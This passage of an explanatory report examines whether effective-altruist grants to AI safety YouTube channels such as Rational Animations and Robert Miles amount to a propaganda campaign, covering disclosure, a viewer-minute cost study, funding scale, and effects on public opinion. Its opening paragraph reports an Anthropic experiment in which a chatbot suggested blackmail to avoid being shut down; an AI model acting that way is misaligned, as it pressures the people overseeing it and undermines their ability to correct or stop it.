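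Creators also have a reason to be alarming apart from grants, which is that alarming titles can attract more views. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species and mentored Frame fellows, described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

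### Sabine Hossenfelder's account

In September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube following, said she had found evidence of an offer of money to present AI as deadly. She added that the AI industry pays creators too. If the offer required her to reach that conclusion, it was an attempt at editorial control.

Accounts differ on who approached her and what they wanted. 4 gravitons' *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), a post on a physics blog, says that effective altruists "apparently" reached out. It describes their grants as money for educational videos about AI risks, and names no organisation, sum or contract terms. Paying someone to explain a risk is very different from paying them to say that AI will kill people. Without the text of the offer, her account can't be used as evidence against any particular EA funder.

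The blog's author thinks the pitch would have been reasonable for other YouTubers. Foundations and government agencies have long paid for educational television because they want children to learn certain things. Some YouTubers do the same job as educational television, but others, including Hossenfelder, have viewers who come for their independent judgement and would rightly object to such a grant.

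Foundations outside EA also fund YouTube channels in this way. Carnegie Corporation's *Complexly* (2026) records a two-year grant for a SciShow series on nuclear risk, including the consequences of current nuclear policies. Carnegie specified the subject more narrowly than Open Philanthropy did for Rational Animations. The comparison shows that a grant for videos about a danger is normal, but the two dangers differ in how disputed they are. Nobody doubts that nuclear weapons exist and can kill millions of people, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. Paying a creator to explain one side of a disputed question also helps that side win.

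### What viewers were told

The funders didn't hide their grants to the two channels, and Habryka published his doubts. But few people look up a channel's grants before watching an animated video about AI.

The Future of Life Institute requires all recipients of its creator programme to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", but the programme's page doesn't name them. If creators comply, their viewers will learn about the funding, though outsiders have no list of recipients to check.

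At the very end of Rational Animations' film with ControlAI, the narrator thanks "our friends at ControlAI" and says that "it's because of their support that you can watch it now". Viewers who stopped early would have missed this acknowledgment. The narrator does not mention that ControlAI's founder co-wrote the script. Rational Animations disclosed that in its post on the EA Forum, which has a much smaller and friendlier audience. Even the critic at fromjason.xyz did not accuse SciShow of hiding ControlAI's payment.

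The rules are clearer for sponsorships than for grants. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion in a video, but a general grant doesn't pay for promotion. Neither Open Philanthropy's notes nor the LTFF's 2020 report mentions a duty to tell viewers. That left the decision to Miles and Rational Animations, and someone could test what they did by going through the credits and descriptions of their videos from the years of the grants. Until someone publishes such a check, neither the charge that the two channels kept their EA funding from viewers nor the claim that they routinely disclosed it is proven.

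## Whether the grants amount to a propaganda campaign

In the textbook *Propaganda & Persuasion*, the communication scholars Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell define propaganda broadly, as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape what people think and do in order to serve the propagandist's purpose. A message can fit that definition and still be true. Anti-smoking campaigns and charities' efforts to make voters care about climate change both fit it. Open Philanthropy's grants to Rational Animations do too, because the funder wanted to win people over to a cause and paid for years of videos that could help.

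People who use "propaganda" as an accusation usually mean something narrower, that the persuader also deceives the audience or hides who is behind the message. The evidence for that is much weaker, since the funders published the grants and the creators already held the views in question. The closest case to concealment is Rational Animations' film with ControlAI. The narrator didn't mention that ControlAI's founder had co-written it.

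The broad definition covers so much ordinary advocacy that saying the grants meet it is not a serious accusation. But critics such as David Sacks also say the grants are part of a campaign that has turned the public against AI. For that to be true, the funders would need a common purpose, enough money to matter, and some success in changing public opinion.

### Common purpose

The funders did share the aim of getting more people to work on catastrophic risks, which is closer to recruitment than to mass persuasion. A channel that led a few hundred computer science students to become safety researchers would have done what the LTFF hoped for, even if the rest of the public never heard of it.

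The best evidence of how donors think about these videos is the September 2025 study by Abramovitch and Austin, which tried to work out how much useful attention each AI safety channel gets for its money. Its unit is the "quality-adjusted viewer-minute":

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share of the video watched × audience × fidelity × message

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. The audience factor is 1 for an average person anywhere in the world and higher for viewers who have more influence or are at a turning point in their careers. Fidelity is how well a video gets its point across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles. The message factor ranges from 1, for the message the donor most wants people to hear, to −1, for the opposite. In Abramovitch's example, a donor most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and cares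 half as much about a call to pause AI, so a video calling for a pause scores 0.5.

Miles' channel shows how the formula works. The study estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of his videos and that the channel had cost $1 million, which gives 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar. His audience factor was 12, and his fidelity was 1 because his videos were the standard. If his message also scores 1, the result is about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For the same videos, a donor who liked the message half as much would get about 190, and one who wanted AI developed as fast as possible might get −379.

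Drew Spartz's channel Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution ranked near the top. Both earned money from their content, which lowered their net cost. Rational Animations came eighth, although it had the most views of any channel on the list. Abramovitch explained that it had spent more than all the others combined.

Several creators disputed the data. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips about AI safety, told Abramovitch and Austin that they had undercounted the time people spent watching his TikTok videos by a factor of ten, and had put his costs at $24,000 when he had done only $8,000 worth of work on his grant. With his own figures, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch agreed to correct the viewing time but stood by the costs, because he had counted unpaid work for everyone. Trazzi also found that they had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with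 the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, when the podcast itself had about 1 million. Liron Shapira, who hosts the show Doom Debates, objected that the method penalises new channels, which spend money before they have an audience.

Miles thought the study had underrated him too. It had assumed costs of $1 million when his grants came to about $300,000, and it had left out his Computerphile videos, which he estimated had more than twice the viewing time of his own channel. With both changes, his score would be 12 to 15 times higher. He admitted that he hadn't kept good track of his grants and had thought the total was larger.

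The audience scores are weaker still. Miles got a high score because Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them named him. Three said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch had met most of these people at a weekly social event and at Mox, a San Francisco venue connected to Manifund. Their answers show how well known Miles is among people already close to AI safety, but are little evidence about his other viewers.

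A critic would cite the study because it treats attention as something donors can buy, and values each minute partly by how much the donors agree with the message. Manifund, which published the study, was already hosting fundraising for AI safety videos and said it might do more. Mox then used similar numbers to promote a paid fellowship for twenty creators. It advertised "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", in which each dollar would yield about two hours of people's time, and that wording suggests an aim beyond education.

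A defender could cite the same study as evidence that no one had been running a coordinated campaign. It came out after all the known grants to Miles and Rational Animations, and Abramovitch presented it as a first attempt because he could find hardly any public comparisons of this kind. The channel that received the most money ranked eighth, which would be unlikely if a campaign had been buying attention efficiently for years. The formula's message factor also doesn't prescribe a particular message. Abramovitch called it perhaps the most subjective part and invited readers to put in their own values, so two donors who disagreed about pausing AI would rank the channels differently.

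The defender has the stronger argument about the past grants, but the critic's reading fits the newer programmes better because their organisers had the study and were recruiting dozens of creators.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, said its staff often disagreed about which grants were worth making. He said Open Philanthropy had given far more to global health than to AI and was happy to work with people who strongly criticised it. It also looked for right-of-centre groups to support. Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some of that work, so Open Philanthropy recommended those grants to other donors.

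Muehlhauser was just as open about his own views. Since 2010 he has thought that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, probably everyone will die or lose nearly all power over their lives, though he is less sure once he takes other people's opinions into account. He wants people who believe this to argue for it loudly and repeatedly, because he thinks the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk is a lack of political will. But he thinks public argument is only a small part of the work, and that most concrete progress has come from dozens of people working for years out of public view.

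That makes him a believer who wants the public to hear the case. A critic may fairly call that a motive for propaganda, but he probably wasn't spreading a fear he didn't share. Others in the movement thought he had made the funding sound too open. One replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and that publicly criticising Moskovitz could hurt an applicant's chances. If so, grantees had a reason to stay close to the donor's views even without instructions.

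### Scale

By October 2026, Weiss-Blatt's total for the whole field had reached $2.879 billion. That figure combines grants already paid, transfers between organisations, and future commitments. Transfers can inflate a total because the same dollar may be counted both when a donor gives it to a fund and when the fund passes it on. Commitments may also change. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, but The Next Web reported that the funder called the increase a one-off surge.

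According to the latest listings, Open Philanthropy's grants to Rational Animations and the LTFF's grants to Miles come to about $3.1 million, or 0.1% of Weiss-Blatt's total. Including the roughly $7 million for Kurzgesagt would raise the share to about 0.4%, although those contracts covered much more than AI.

Most of the money was aimed at elite institutions rather than the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging these institutions to take existential risk seriously. The people this drew in took jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and government agencies. Social video was a change of strategy. A critic could reasonably find the earlier strategy more worrying, since a few well-placed officials can affect policy more than a million viewers can, but it did not involve YouTube.

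Still, 0.1% is a misleading measure of influence, because videos cost much less than AI research. A funder can spend a tiny part of its budget on video and still pay for much of what people watch on a narrow subject. Few channels were devoted to AI safety when these grants began. People have watched Miles' channel for more than 770,000 hours, and the LTFF gave him less than $360,000. The channel with the most views in Abramovitch and Austin's comparison was the one that Open Philanthropy had funded.

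It would be useful to know what share of all viewing about AI risk EA money paid for, but nobody seems to have calculated it. That calculation would have to include news clips, interviews with AI company executives and popular podcasts. Abramovitch and Austin couldn't agree on whether Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews reach many people in the industry, belonged on their list. They left him out, and including him would have made the funded channels look less dominant.

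### Effect on public opinion

Sacks said that distrust of AI was manufactured. If EA-funded videos had manufactured it, the fears they promote should be prominent among the public's reasons for distrust. But the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of AI, found that existential risk ranked lowest among people's worries about the technology, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, who had every reason to want the message to get through, complained in the same article of a "massive awareness gap with the public".

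This is good evidence against Sacks's explanation for the distrust he described in 2025. It doesn't show that people were unconcerned about extinction, because they could rank it last among their worries and still worry about it. It also doesn't show that the funders weren't attempting a propaganda campaign, because they could have run one that failed.

Opinion then moved quickly in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His posts had drawn 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote about them later that month. Johnston cited polling by Blue Rose Research which suggested that AI's salience, or how much it is on people's minds, had risen more in one week than in the whole of the previous year. The polling doesn't show how many people came to fear extinction, but the timing suggests that Coxon's resignation and the weeks of news coverage that followed caused the jump in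 salience. No video by Rational Animations or Miles had a comparable effect.

A viewer could become frightened of AI by listening to the industry alone. According to Axios, people were alarmed to discover that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, with some putting them at 10%, 20% or far higher. Some of these researchers build the systems themselves. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for ways to control the pace of development, and the heads of several companies later backed the idea.

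Goertzel would reply that Coxon's network helped to stage his announcement, so the announcement's success should count as the movement's. If he is right, the movement can plan an effective media event. That would support the broader charge of a campaign, but it would not be evidence that grants to animated explainers changed anyone's mind years earlier. The videos may have prepared some people to take Coxon seriously. To test this, researchers would have to compare viewers with similar people who hadn't watched, and no published study of the two channels appears to have done so.

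The closest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about extinction risks. It surveyed people who had seen articles or videos about the danger from AI and found that, on average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk and kept the new view. That is a large effect, but the organisation was measuring its own work, most of which was in newspapers and magazines. People answering a survey may also pay closer attention than people scrolling through YouTube. The organisation's founder estimated that its work had persuaded 1.8 million people, but conceded that the audience figures behind this estimate might be too high.

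There is also some evidence about whether the videos lead viewers to act. In May 2025 the small channel Siliconversations released a video urging viewers to email their political representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one per 40 views. Rational Animations' film with ControlAI got about 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, according to Trazzi, who had talked to people at both organisations. He thought the smaller channel did so well because its whole video was about sending the email, instead of discussing AI risk in general and adding a link.

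So videos can get people to act, at least when viewers are asked to do one easy thing. The comparison also suggests that Rational Animations, the most expensive channel, was not especially good at mobilising viewers politically. Its film may have changed viewers' beliefs without getting them to write to anyone, but view counts don't measure that.

### Money on the other side

The AI industry and its allies also pay to influence opinion. Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to the super PAC Leading the Future, has paid online creators to promote a message friendlier to the industry. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That is over thirty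 times the grants to the two YouTube channels, but the comparison is loose because super PACs spend most of their money on elections.

The super PACs are more fairly compared with the safety movement's own political spending, which has also grown. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, October 2026) describes the money that supporters of AI safety were putting into that year's elections, when both sides were trying to influence the public.

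Johnston's analysis, published in the newsletter Model Republic, is the most detailed attempt to trace the backlash that followed Coxon's resignation. With the help of AI tools, he ran keyword searches that collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts attacking the AI safety movement. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had existed long before the resignation and spiked just after it.

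Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the White House. They included the industry-affiliated groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, as well as Andreessen Horowitz and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. But Johnston also found that some commentators with no known industry ties, among them Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who think talk of extinction is industry hype.

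Johnston is a party to the dispute. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the large AI companies, and he wants AI regulated. As with Weiss-Blatt's map, links between accounts don't prove that anyone coordinated them. Many people who already disliked effective altruism could also produce a sudden burst of similar posts by reacting to the same news on the same day. Because Johnston searched for accounts making these attacks, his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry.

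He concluded that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Even if he is right, that doesn't refute the accusation against the targets, because industry money doesn't change what Open Philanthropy paid for or what viewers knew. Likewise, critics of the industry can't dismiss its arguments for lighter regulation by pointing to Andreessen Horowitz's donations.
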